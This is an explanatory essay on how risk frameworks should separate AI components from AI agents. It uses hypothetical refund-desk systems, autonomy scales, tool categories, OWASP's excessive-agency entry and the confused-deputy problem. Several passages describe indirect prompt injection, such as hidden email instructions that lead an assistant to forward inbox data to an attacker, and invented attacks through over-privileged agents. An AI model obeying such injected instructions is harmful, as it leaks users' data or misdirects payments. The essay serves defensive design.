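# Where risk frameworks should draw the line between AI components and AI agents

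## Components, agents and what separate risk treatment means

A large language model is a trained network that turns an input into an output, both usually text. One company might use a model to draft paragraphs that an employee edits, while another connects the same model to a search engine, a mailbox and a payment system and leaves it to finish a job. Risk frameworks are the laws, standards and guidance that set out what an organisation should check when it uses a technology. Their writers mostly agree that the second company has more to check, but disagree about where the extra checking should start.

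People usually frame the disagreement as a question of when to call a model the core of an agent rather than a component of an application. Nobody has settled this question. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), a report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found no consensus and described properties that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The European Commission, answering questions about the EU's AI Act, notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that the Act does not treat agents as a separate category. Anyone who runs one of these systems still has to decide how to check it.

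### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a $60 kettle arrived cracked, and asks for the money back.

In a plain application, code picks up the message, adds the shop's refund policy and an instruction to draft a polite reply, and sends it all to the model. The model returns a draft, which the code puts on a clerk's screen. The clerk checks the order, edits and sends the reply, and decides whether to pay the refund. The code calls the model only once, and nothing outside the application changes until the clerk acts. The model here is a component, meaning a part of an application in which the surrounding code or people decide what happens with the model's output.

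In the agent version, the code gives the model a goal (close this case), the customer's message and a list of tools. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Then a loop starts:

1. The model reads everything it has so far and chooses a next step, say looking up the order.
2. It writes a structured request that names the tool and the inputs: order search, this customer's email address.
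3. The surrounding code runs the search and adds the result to the text: one kettle, $60, delivered nine days ago.
4. The model reads the longer text and chooses again. It might look up the policy, email the customer for a photo, or call the payment tool for $60.
5. When the model returns an ordinary answer with no tool request in it, the code stops the loop.

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a 2026 post by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the same cycle with an expense claim. A hotel charge is rejected because it exceeds the nightly cap. The model has no information about the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. No programmer scripted that step. People want agents because they can take unscripted steps like this one, but this also means a tester can't list beforehand everything an agent will do.

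In this loop, the model requests an action and other software carries it out. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." In both versions of the refund desk, the model takes in text and produces text, and a payment request is only a string of characters until a program acts on it. Inspecting the model alone will therefore not reveal which version a shop is running. Between the request and its execution, the shop can refuse a payment, cap it or hold it for a person to review. But the shop doesn't always control that step. For some tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and several searches can happen before the shop's application gets anything back.

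Loops also accumulate mistakes. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide for developers, warns of higher costs and compounding errors. If each step is right 98% of the time, and errors are independent and never repaired, a case that takes eight steps comes out right about 85% of the time, though testing single steps would give a figure of 98%. The 85% is only a rough guide, because real agents sometimes notice and repair their errors.

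### The parts and their names

The harness is the software that feeds the model its context, runs its tool calls and loops the results back. Older texts, including Toner and colleagues', call it scaffolding. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) says the harness mediates between model output and outside action, maintains state from one model call to the next, constrains which actions the model may select, and keeps memory, observations and recovery outside the model. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails a model works under. Here, "harness" has the wider sense.

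A system is the model together with its harness, tools, memory, permissions and human users, as deployed. European law draws a similar line. The Commission cites a recital of the AI Act under which models are essential components of AI systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. Where the line falls can be disputed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recounts the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Regulators argued that its system violated privacy rights, and the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral model, separate from the database of faces. Clearview went on operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. This difference was mostly due to privacy law, so the case shows that a company can contest the boundary but gives little evidence about whether doing so succeeds.

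An agent is a system in which a model chooses the next steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. This definition covers the whole system, whereas Anthropic applies the term to the model, defining an agent as "an AI model that directs its own processes and tool use". Under Anthropic's definition, a company that has approved the model may believe it has approved the agent.

The evidence favours assessing the agent as a whole. Liu recalls an early demonstration in which OpenAI's now outdated GPT-3.5 improved from 48.1% to 95.1% on a coding test when developers wrapped it in an iterative loop, beating the stronger GPT-4 answering in one attempt. The point seems to hold for newer models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, reported in July that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match top-tier models at security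 work. Anthropic makes a similar point about risk, warning that a poorly configured harness or an overly permissive tool can undermine a well-trained model.

### Five versions of the refund desk

The rest of the discussion tests each proposed marker on five versions of one refund desk. They may all use the same model.

| | What the model does | What happens without a clerk |
|---|---|---|
| System A | Drafts replies to refund requests | Nothing. A clerk sends the replies and pays the refunds |
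| System B | Does what it does in A, and also reads customer records and incoming mail | Nothing. The model cannot change anything |
| System C | Does what it does in B, and also writes notes to itself for later cases | The notes carry over into later cases. A clerk still sends and pays |
| System D | Labels a request, and does nothing else | Fixed code acts on the label and pays refunds of up to $200 |
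| System E | Chooses among search, email and payment tools until the case is closed | Searches, emails and payments, in whatever order the model chooses |

Only System E is plainly an agent under the definition above. The examples deliberately include harder cases. In System D, the model has no tools and makes no plan, yet a wrong label triggers a payment that nobody checks. System C can't send or pay anything, but a misleading email that arrives on Monday may still influence a draft on Friday.

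D and E are plausible cases. *Building effective agents* gives separating refund requests from other customer queries as an example of a fixed workflow, and lists issuing refunds among the actions that suit a customer support agent.

### Why the textbook definition does not sort them

Computer science has had a definition of "agent" for decades. In the version that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook made standard, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Roli based on that book, lists humans, robots, software bots and thermostats as examples.

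The problem with defining an agent as anything that perceives and acts is that a thermostat qualifies, because it senses the temperature and switches the heating. System D also qualifies, since it receives a request and sends a payment. Even System A does on a generous reading. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of another AI textbook, by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts among agents an advising system "whose perceptions and actions are mediated by human beings", which describes System A and its clerk fairly well. The section calls this an "all-encompassing view" and extends it to society itself. The international standard for AI terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, is about as broad. According to oneM2M's *Agentic AI*, the standard counts any automated thing as an AI agent if it senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts in pursuit of its goals.

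This usage suits the textbooks' purpose, which is to have one vocabulary for everything from a heater to a team of robots. A risk manager who adopted that vocabulary would put all five refund desks in the same category as the office thermostat.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, first defines an agent in its threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025) as software that perceives and acts, and that reasons and pursues its objectives autonomously. The guide then quotes a more demanding definition, in which an intelligent agent acts appropriately for its circumstances and goals, adapts when these change, learns from experience, and makes appropriate choices within its limits. It credits this definition to Russell and Norvig, but the wording is nearly that of Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 1.1*, so the credit is probably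 wrong.

This definition fails in a different way. It excludes the thermostat, which learns nothing, but it arguably also excludes System E if the model starts every case afresh. And because it requires appropriate action, a refund agent that pays the wrong customers would no longer count as an agent just when someone most needs to manage it. A risk framework has to cover agents that behave badly too. After quoting the definition, OWASP lists what agents typically have, namely planning and reasoning, memory, and the use of tools. These are much closer to markers that someone could check.

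### What separate risk treatment adds

A company that runs a refund application already has an owner, some tests and some logs for it. Separate risk treatment means also giving the model-based system inside the application its own inventory entry, accountable owner, identity, threat model, tests, approval rules and monitoring.

The fullest official account of separate risk treatment is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies want a registry of agents that operators regularly check against the agents actually running, and they want any unregistered agent denied access. Each agent should have its own cryptographic keys, so that the payment log at the refund desk would record System E as the payer, not just "customer service". Company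 policy should specify who owns the risk and who is legally accountable.

The threat model, which describes who might attack the system and how, should draw on lists of threats specific to agents. Testers should vary the agent's tools, model and degree of autonomy, because results under one set-up may not carry over to another. Designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval. Monitoring should cover tool calls, memory and internal steps as well as inputs and outputs.

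Separate treatment means listing the agent as its own item in existing processes, not creating a separate department. The same agencies advise organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks, on the grounds that AI systems are fundamentally IT systems.

### What each mistake costs

One of the two ways a shop can misclassify System E is to treat it as a component of its customer service software. The application's tests then check that replies are polite and accurate. Nobody tests whether a customer's email can get the system to issue a second refund, because the application is recorded as only writing replies. If money goes missing, the software team is responsible for the application and the finance team for the payment account, but neither is responsible for the sequence of choices that connected the two.

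The agencies describe two similar, invented scenarios. In one, an organisation lets an agent sort support tickets, adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In the other, an attacker acts through an over-privileged procurement agent, and the audit logs look legitimate because every action carries a trusted agent's identity. Because the scenarios are invented, they show how such a failure could happen but not how often it does.

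The opposite mistake is to treat every component as an agent. System A would get cryptographic keys it has no use for and a threat model full of attacks on tools it doesn't have. For one system, this is merely wasteful. But *Building effective agents* advised in 2024 that single model calls, with some retrieval and examples, are usually enough for many applications. Agents have spread since then, but if the advice still holds for a good share of uses, a company will have many System As for each System E, and reviewing them all as agents will leave staff less time to review the System Es.

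Controls can also become less effective when overused. Anthropic reports that when a task needs dozens of approvals, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts. It gives no figure and sells a product with a feature meant to fix the problem, but the observation is plausible. Similarly, the agencies warn that agent logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to extract. Fully logging every drafting tool would add to that volume.

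For a single system that can pay out money, misclassifying an agent as a component looks clearly worse than misclassifying a component as an agent. Across a whole company, it is less obvious which mistake is worse, because classifying too many components as agents draws attention away from the few systems that need it.

Almost anything added to a system goes along with more risk, so showing this for a marker such as tools or memory is not enough to justify separate treatment. For each marker, a framework has to establish whether the system needs a different kind of control or only more of a control it already has. Google's *Focus on Agents*, an addition to the company's AI security framework, leans towards the second answer, distinguishing an agent's "rogue actions" from insecure integrated components by the model's degree of functionality or agency. The six agencies lean somewhat towards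 the first when they caution that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to autonomous agents. If System B needs only tighter access rules than System A, the shop can extend its existing review. But if System E needs tests of whole cases from first email to final payment, which nobody would run on System A, the shop has to start doing something new somewhere between A and E.

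## Control over the steps: fixed workflows, agents and degrees of autonomy

The most common proposal is to call a system an agent when the model, rather than the programmer, determines what happens next. Under this proposal, System D is a component because a programmer wrote down what follows from every label, while System E is an agent.

### Where the marker comes from

Current usage owes a lot to *Building effective agents*, by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, which Anthropic published in December 2024. *Building effective agents* uses "agentic systems" to cover both workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths written in advance, and agents, in which the model directs its own process and decides how to use its tools. One of its workflow patterns is routing, where a model classifies an input and code sends it down the matching path. Under these definitions, System D is a workflow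 and System E is an agent.

The division is harder to apply to two other patterns that Schluntz and Zhang class as workflows. In orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks a task into pieces, hands them to other models and combines the results. The programmer has decided that the task will be split, but leaves the model to decide how. In evaluator-optimizer, one model call produces an output and another criticises it, in a loop. In their search example, the evaluator decides whether to search again, so a model directly determines the next step.

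Anthropic has since reworded its definition more than once. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports a move to a simpler definition, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The programmer Simon Willison wrote in September 2025 that AI engineers may finally have settled on nearly the same phrase, adding that the loop serves a goal. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use its models, drops the loop from the definition and counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions. The company has no reliable way to link its customers' separate requests into sessions, which would have made loops hard to identify. Two months later, Anthropic returned to defining an agent as a model that directs its own processes instead of following a fixed script.

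System E is an agent under all of these wordings, while System D is excluded by all of them because its model has no tools. The wording matters for the systems in between. If the model in System B can write one database query per case and then has to stop, System B is arguably an agent under the customer study's definition, but not under the loop definition.

### Three ways to grade autonomy

Several researchers have replaced the single line between components and agents with a scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles remotely. The newer scales for AI agents differ in what they grade and can give the same system nearly opposite ratings.

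Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade how much of a program's flow the model controls. They distinguish five levels:

1. **Simple processor.** The model's output has no effect on what the program does next. System A is one.
2. **Router.** The model's output selects one of the paths that the programmer wrote, as in System D.
3. **Tool call.** The model fills in how a function runs, for instance by writing the search query.
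4. **Multi-step agent.** The model decides which function to run, when, and whether to go on. People decide only which functions exist. System E belongs here.
5. **Fully autonomous agent.** The model writes new code and runs it.

Each level corresponds to a recognisable piece of code. A router is an if-statement with the model's answer as its condition, and a multi-step agent is a loop that the model can end. Anyone who can read the code can therefore assign the level without watching the system run.

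Mitchell and colleagues also claim that risks to people increase as people cede more control. To support this, they collected descriptions of agents from product pages, surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them under values such as accuracy and safety, and reasoned about how each level of autonomy affects each value. For example, an inaccurate model that can call tools may choose the wrong one. This reasoning is sensible, but they did not measure harm. They find that, for some values, more autonomy brings benefits as well as risks.

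Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead grade autonomy by how much the user still has to do. They define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name their five levels after the user's role. To show how the levels differ, they describe an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and computer at every level and is always asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

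- At level 1 the user is an **operator**, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, such as a summary of a page.
- At level 2 the user is a **collaborator**. Both sides plan and work, and the user can edit the plan or take over a task.
- At level 3 the user is a **consultant**. The agent leads and asks for preferences or expertise, and the user may have no direct way to take over.
- At level 4 the user is an **approver**, whom the agent contacts only when it needs something like a password or a signature on a consequential action.
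- At level 5 the user is an **observer**, with activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

The role names can mislead readers who know another scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these levels with those of Morris and colleagues, which are named for the AI's role rather than the person's. In the Morris scale, a "consultant" is an AI that acts only when a person calls on it, whereas in Feng's it is a person whom a fairly independent agent consults.

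Since only the design changes from level to level, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is the developer's decision and separate from capability. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day in the background unsupervised.

The developer chooses the level, and an outside body, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, would check the choice. It would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with given tools in a given environment. To find that level, evaluators would first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent reached a target score, it would be at level 5. If not, they would add approvals, then advice, and so on until it passed.

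This test measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which fits awkwardly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. A refund agent that runs unsupervised and never asks for help, but gets a third of its cases wrong, could fail the unassisted round and be rated below level 5.

A single number may be too little in any case. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions:

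- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction, on a scale they adapted from the levels for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. A system that only observes gets 0 anywhere, and one with comprehensive control over a physical environment gets 5.
- **Goal complexity** runs from having no goal, through breaking a goal into subgoals, to generating new goals.
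- **Generality** is the range of tasks a system can handle.

The extra numbers distinguish between systems with the same autonomy score. In the worked examples, AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, because it can't affect anything outside the game, while Claude gets 3. The two authors rated these now-old systems using their own judgement, and they describe the efficacy scores as rough heuristics that need to be backed by standardised measurements.

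None of these papers rates a refund desk, so the placements below are inferences from the published definitions.

| Scale | What it measures | Who assigns the level | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | The model's control over program flow | Anyone who can read the code | Router, second of five | Multi-step agent, fourth of five |
| Feng and colleagues | How little the design involves the user | The developer, with a proposed outside certifier | Observer, fifth of five, if it counts as an agent | Observer, fifth of five |
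| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality | An assessor, for each deployment | Autonomy 1 or 4, efficacy 2 or 3, goals 1, generality 1 | Autonomy 4, efficacy 2 or 3, goals 3, generality 2 |

Some of these entries are uncertain because the definitions don't quite fit. System D performs a single automated task, which suggests autonomy 1, but it needs no human involvement within its $200 limit, which suggests 4. The efficacy scores depend on the type of environment, and a payment account is hard to classify. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" if people carry out the system's instructions and "physical" if the system handles tangible objects, but a bank transfer made without human involvement fits neither definition.

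The scales differ most on System D. It ranks near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because the model only picks a branch, but at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because nobody checks the payment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts Feng and colleagues' levels and calls for stricter governance at higher levels, so a company that followed it could end up with its strictest controls on a classifier. That would be defensible, since the classifier pays out money.

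Disagreement in the other direction is possible too. Suppose a coding assistant writes a script and waits for the user to approve it before running it. The model creates and executes new code, so the assistant matches the description of Mitchell's top level, even though a person checks every script. (In their text, Mitchell and colleagues reserve the term "fully autonomous" for code that goes beyond predefined constraints, which would probably exempt it.)

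System E's rating on Feng's scale also depends on who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which at a refund desk would be the customer. If System E emails the customer for a photo of the kettle, it is consulting its user and looks more like level 3. The table instead treats the shop as the user.

The word "autonomy" covers both whether the model chooses the steps and whether a person supervises them. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), three researchers read the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Composio had a predetermined order of steps but never consulted a person, while GPT-Academic put no limit on how its steps could unfold but always consulted one. The sample is small, but these two clear cases are enough to show that neither property implies the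 other.

The same exercise gives some evidence that outsiders can assess control over the steps. Agreement among the three raters, measured on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.67 on how an application orders its steps and 0.65 on how it involves people. It was only 0.30 on what actions an application could take, partly because developers had added their own tools.

### The argument from unlisted steps

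If outsiders can check who chooses the steps, a framework still needs a reason to care. The main argument goes like this:

1. When a model chooses the steps, nobody can list in advance the sequences it will take.
2. Reviewers can't approve sequences that nobody has listed, so reviewing each step before release isn't enough.
3. Tests therefore have to cover whole sequences of actions, from the customer's first email to the closed case.
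4. The review of an ordinary component includes no such tests, so a system whose model chooses the steps needs separate treatment.

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* explains why the sequences are hard to list. It sorts systems into four levels. At level 0, one request leads to one model call, and at level 1, to several calls in a fixed order. At level 2, the model can choose between branches at fixed points, but the program never returns to an earlier point, so a reviewer can in principle write down every path. Most routers are at this level, and System D fits best here too. Level 3 adds a loop, and the number of possible paths multiplies with every step. System E is at level 3. If it takes eight steps and chooses among three tools at each, there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible sequences of tool calls, not counting differences in the emails it writes or the amounts it pays.

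A double refund shows why reviewing single steps isn't enough. System E refunds the customer $60 for the kettle, looks up the order, gets an outdated record that shows no refund, and pays $60 again. Each lookup is permitted and each payment is well within any sensible limit, so the fault is only in the sequence. OWASP likewise warns that agents can combine tools in unexpected ways that get around the restrictions on each one.

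But reviewers can control the sequences without listing them, by limiting what any sequence can do. A payment tool that blocks a second refund on the same order prevents the double payment in all 6,561 sequences. NVIDIA recommends a more general limit called taint tracing, in which the software marks a run once it has received untrusted data and from then on blocks sensitive tools or asks for fresh approval. At a refund desk, every case starts with an untrusted email, so a clerk would have to approve every payment, and the shop would lose much of what it wanted from System E.

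Limits also stop only the failures that somebody anticipated. Running whole cases is still a good way to discover others, but the tests cover only a sample of the possible sequences. If 1,000 independent test cases produce no double refund, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 300 in every 100,000 cases. This estimate also assumes that the test cases resemble real ones, which they won't if an attacker is writing the emails.

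Suppose a programmer builds a refund system that asks the model 30 yes-or-no questions in sequence, with a different branch for each answer. It has no loop and the programmer wrote every branch, so it counts as a workflow under Anthropic's definition and as level 2 on NVIDIA's scale. But it has 2^30 paths, more than a billion, and no reviewer will list them all, even though it is possible in principle.

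Plenty of ordinary software also has too many paths to list, so this problem is not specific to agents. The workflow is still easier to review than System E because its code provides a map of the possible paths. A reviewer can find each place where the code calls the payment tool and check that no path passes through two of them. The work this takes is proportional to the size of the map, not the number of paths. System E has no such map, apart from whatever its harness forbids. The argument would be better if it opened with the missing map instead of the number of paths.

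Now suppose an agent can loop any number of times, but its only tools are a calculator, a date converter and a search of the shop's published refund policy. No programmer set its sequences of steps in advance, and nobody can list them all. Yet the worst it can do is waste computing time and give a wrong answer. A clerk can check the answer just as they check System A's drafts, and the steps that led to it hardly matter.

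The premises about listing and reviewing are true here, but they don't justify separate treatment. The argument also needs the premise that some sequence of permitted steps could do harm before anyone checks the result. That is true of System E but not of the harmless agent.

NVIDIA similarly concludes that higher autonomy makes a system less predictable but not in itself riskier, and that the risk comes mostly from the tools. This appears to contradict Mitchell and colleagues, but the disagreement is partly about what a level measures. Mitchell's scale combines tool use with control over program flow, while NVIDIA assesses them separately. NVIDIA's approach seems better for deciding which systems need their own review, because Mitchell's scale classes both the harmless agent and System E as multi-step agents, even though they don't need the same tests.

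Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also complicates the argument because its model can write its own workflow. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) describes a feature that lets the model write a script for a particular task, and the script then coordinates many other agents. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* gives the number of agents as tens to hundreds in one session.

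The model chooses the steps here, but it writes many of them into a script before they run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can read the script, approve it, save it and run it again. The script can't use the clock or random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls. A person can see these steps just before a run, but a reviewer still can't see them when the software is released.

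This makes part of the path known in advance, but the agents that the script starts still choose their own steps, and a script can keep starting them until they find nothing new. Users can also turn off the approval prompt. The label "workflow" is now almost uninformative, because Anthropic's 2024 guide used it for paths fixed in advance and the company now uses it for paths that the model creates for the task at hand.

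### When the deployer or the user sets the autonomy

Another objection is that control over the steps isn't a property of the software. Cihon and colleagues explain that one setting in AutoGen determines whether an agent asks a person for input after every step, continues until someone tells it to stop, or never waits for input. Users of Anthropic's apps can choose, for each action, whether to always allow it, require approval or block it. Anthropic's study of customer use concluded that the model, the user and the product together create autonomy. It also found that experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals about twice as often as new users.

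Suppose the shop reviews System E in March, when a clerk has to approve each payment. In November the queue gets long and a manager selects "always allow". The model, tools and code stay the same, so there is no software release, which is the shop's usual trigger for a new review. Autonomy can also increase without a change in settings. If the clerk starts approving payments without reading them, System E is officially at level 4 but close to level 5 in practice. System A can also become more autonomous this way if clerks send every draft unread.

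Autonomy can change within one task. Claude Code has a mode in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan at the start instead of approving each action. A user who spends a few minutes editing the plan and then leaves Claude Code to work alone for an hour goes from collaborator to observer.

Proposals for repeated review only partly address this. Feng and colleagues would require developers to renew an autonomy certificate when the agent's technical specifications or environment change, but a change in a clerk's attention would not trigger renewal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue for regular reappraisal of each deployment, which would catch the November change, though perhaps not before January.

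The objection is strong against scales that grade supervision, but much weaker against the narrower marker of who chooses the steps. The model in System E chose to make the payment, whether or not the clerk reads the request. Selecting "always allow" doesn't turn System D into System E, or E into D. Somebody would have to change the loop or the tools, and reviewers can detect that kind of change in a software review.

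A shop could therefore use control over the steps, together with what those steps can do, to decide whether System E needs its own entry and whole-case tests. Since supervision can vary, the shop could review the system under the loosest setting anyone there can select. Feng's certificates would work roughly this way, since they state a maximum level. The drawback is that many products offer some automatic approval, so most of them would get the highest rating. A shop that wants a lighter review would have to remove the "always allow" option for payments, so that a clerk still has to approve them under the loosest setting.

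## Tools: reading, writing and running code

A system's tools mostly determine what its steps can do. Under a common rule of thumb, a model therefore counts as an agent from its first tool call, regardless of who chooses the steps. The rule is easy to apply because reviewers can look up the list of tools in most harnesses.

But this rule doesn't sort the refund desks well. A programmer could build System B in two ways. In one, the model requests a search of customer records and the harness runs it. In the other, ordinary code looks up the sender's records and adds them to the model's input before calling the model once. The tool version lets the model choose whose records to fetch, but if the programmer limits the search to the sender's own account, the model gets the same information either way and the clerk sees the same drafts. The rule still classes the first version as an agent and the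 second as a component. It also classes System D as a component because it has no tools, even though it pays out money.

Counting tools doesn't help much either. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, point out that one connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store code, lets a model both read proposed changes and commit new code, while four different search tools all do the same thing. They suggest classifying systems by their capabilities, meaning the actions a system can carry out on its own. This is an improvement, but they add that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier, which again ties risk to a count. Most shops would worry more about a program that can only pay refunds, which has one of their capabilities, than about an assistant that can hold a conversation, interpret photos and search the web, which has three.

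### Four kinds of tool

It is more useful to sort tools by what a call permits.

| Kind of tool | Example at the refund desk | Worst result of a bad call |
|---|---|---|
| Reads fixed data | Search of the shop's refund policy | A wrong answer |
| Reads material that outsiders can write | Incoming mail, delivery notes, web pages | Someone else's instructions reach the model |
| Changes records or sends messages | Payments, emails to customers | Money or data leaves the shop |
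| Runs open-ended code | A code interpreter connected to the order database | Whatever the interpreter's account and network connection allow |

Whether data counts as fixed depends on who wrote it, not on where the shop stores it. The shop owns the order database, but customers wrote the delivery notes in it. Microsoft (2025) warns that indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) can arrive in any text that an attacker can influence, including the data that a tool returns. The attacker can use a plain text file and needs no special format.

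The difference between reading and acting matters because an attack usually needs both. According to NVIDIA, the attacker must get data into the system, and that data must be able to trigger a downstream effect. A system with a sensitive tool may therefore be fairly low-risk if outside text never reaches the system. A system that reads anything may also be fairly low-risk if it has no sensitive tools and somebody validates its output. NVIDIA treats a tool as potentially sensitive if it needs a user's delegated authorisation or changes something physical. The payment tool in System E easily meets that test.

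Tools that run open-ended code need their own category because one such tool can do the work of all the others. OWASP gives the example of an application that only needs to write output to a file. If the developer lets it do this by running system commands, it can run any other command too, so a tool that only writes files would be safer. When a system does need to run code, a reviewer learns almost nothing from the list of tools and has to check which files, accounts and networks the code can reach. An interpreter that can't reach any of these poses little risk.

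### Excessive agency and its three causes

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* deals with systems that can do more than they should. It defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model outputs, regardless of what made the model malfunction. A hostile email and an ordinary hallucination are both covered. OWASP names three causes:

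- **Excessive functionality.** The system has functions that its job doesn't require. For example, a developer wants a model to read documents and picks a tool that can also delete them.
- **Excessive permissions.** The tool's account can do too much in other systems. A tool for reading a database might log in with an account that can also change and delete entries.
- **Excessive autonomy.** High-impact actions go ahead without an independent check, as when a tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

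OWASP's 2026 edition keeps these causes and moves the entry from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

To show how the causes combine, OWASP describes a personal assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer has chosen a plugin that can send mail as well as read it. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP offers one fix for each cause. The last column below is inferred from how the fixes work.

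| Fix | Cause it removes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use a plugin that can only read mail | Functionality | The login still allows sending, so another plugin could misuse it |
| Log in to the mail service with read-only access | Permissions | The model can still request a send, though the mail service will refuse it |
| Make the user press "send" on every email | Autonomy | The user may approve an email without reading it |

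Any of these fixes could have stopped the forwarding, but the hidden instructions would still reach the model, which might write a misleading summary. For an assistant that only summarises, read-only access looks like the best single fix, because the mail service enforces it whatever the model or the plugin does, and the user loses no function they need. Asking the user to press "send" makes more sense when the assistant also has to send email.

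System E is harder to fix because it needs the payment tool to issue refunds. The shop can't remove the tool, but it can restrict it. The tool could accept only an order number and return the money to the card used for that order. The payment account could be allowed only to issue refunds. OWASP also recommends rate limits, though it notes that these only limit the damage.

Excessive agency is useful for deciding how to repair a system but is a poor basis for classifying one, because "excessive" compares what a system can do with what it needs to do. A carefully built System E might have only the capabilities it needs, and the shop should still test it on whole cases. The email summariser has plenty of capabilities it doesn't need, but giving it a smaller plugin matters more than giving it its own accountable owner and inventory entry.

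### The confused deputy

The attack on the mailbox works because the assistant has access that the attacker lacks. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, after a paper by Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates source code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could tell the compiler which file to write debugging output to. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users couldn't change.

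UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides on the case, describes a user who names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler is the confused deputy because it used its own authority over the billing file to carry out a request from a user who had none.

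Similarly, System E can refund any order, whereas a customer is entitled to a refund only on their own. If the payment service checks only whether System E may issue refunds, every request will pass. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. Ordinary code could attach the verified customer's identity to each payment request, and the payment service could then refuse to refund anyone else's order. The identity has to come from the code because a hostile email might cause the model to supply a false one.

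A programmer can fix the compiler by making it specify whose authority it is using each time it opens a file, but a model is harder to fix. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and data. The model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one text. Developers can mark which part is which and train models to respect the marks, which makes confusion less likely but doesn't rule it out. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the agency advises reducing both the risk and its impact, and considering not using a language model where the system can't tolerate the remaining risk.

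Checking whom an agent is acting for doesn't always help, either. Suppose an employee's assistant reads an email from an outsider. Every access check passes because the assistant is working for the employee, who is entitled to see everything it fetches. The checks don't cover the outsider, who lacks those privileges.

### EchoLeak: what a read-only assistant could leak

Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this type in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's own material. They named it EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot could draw on the employee's mailbox and stored files, internal websites and chat history. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a study of the case, notes that Copilot could not send emails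 on its own. Most people would have called it read-only, since it fetched documents and put an answer on the screen.

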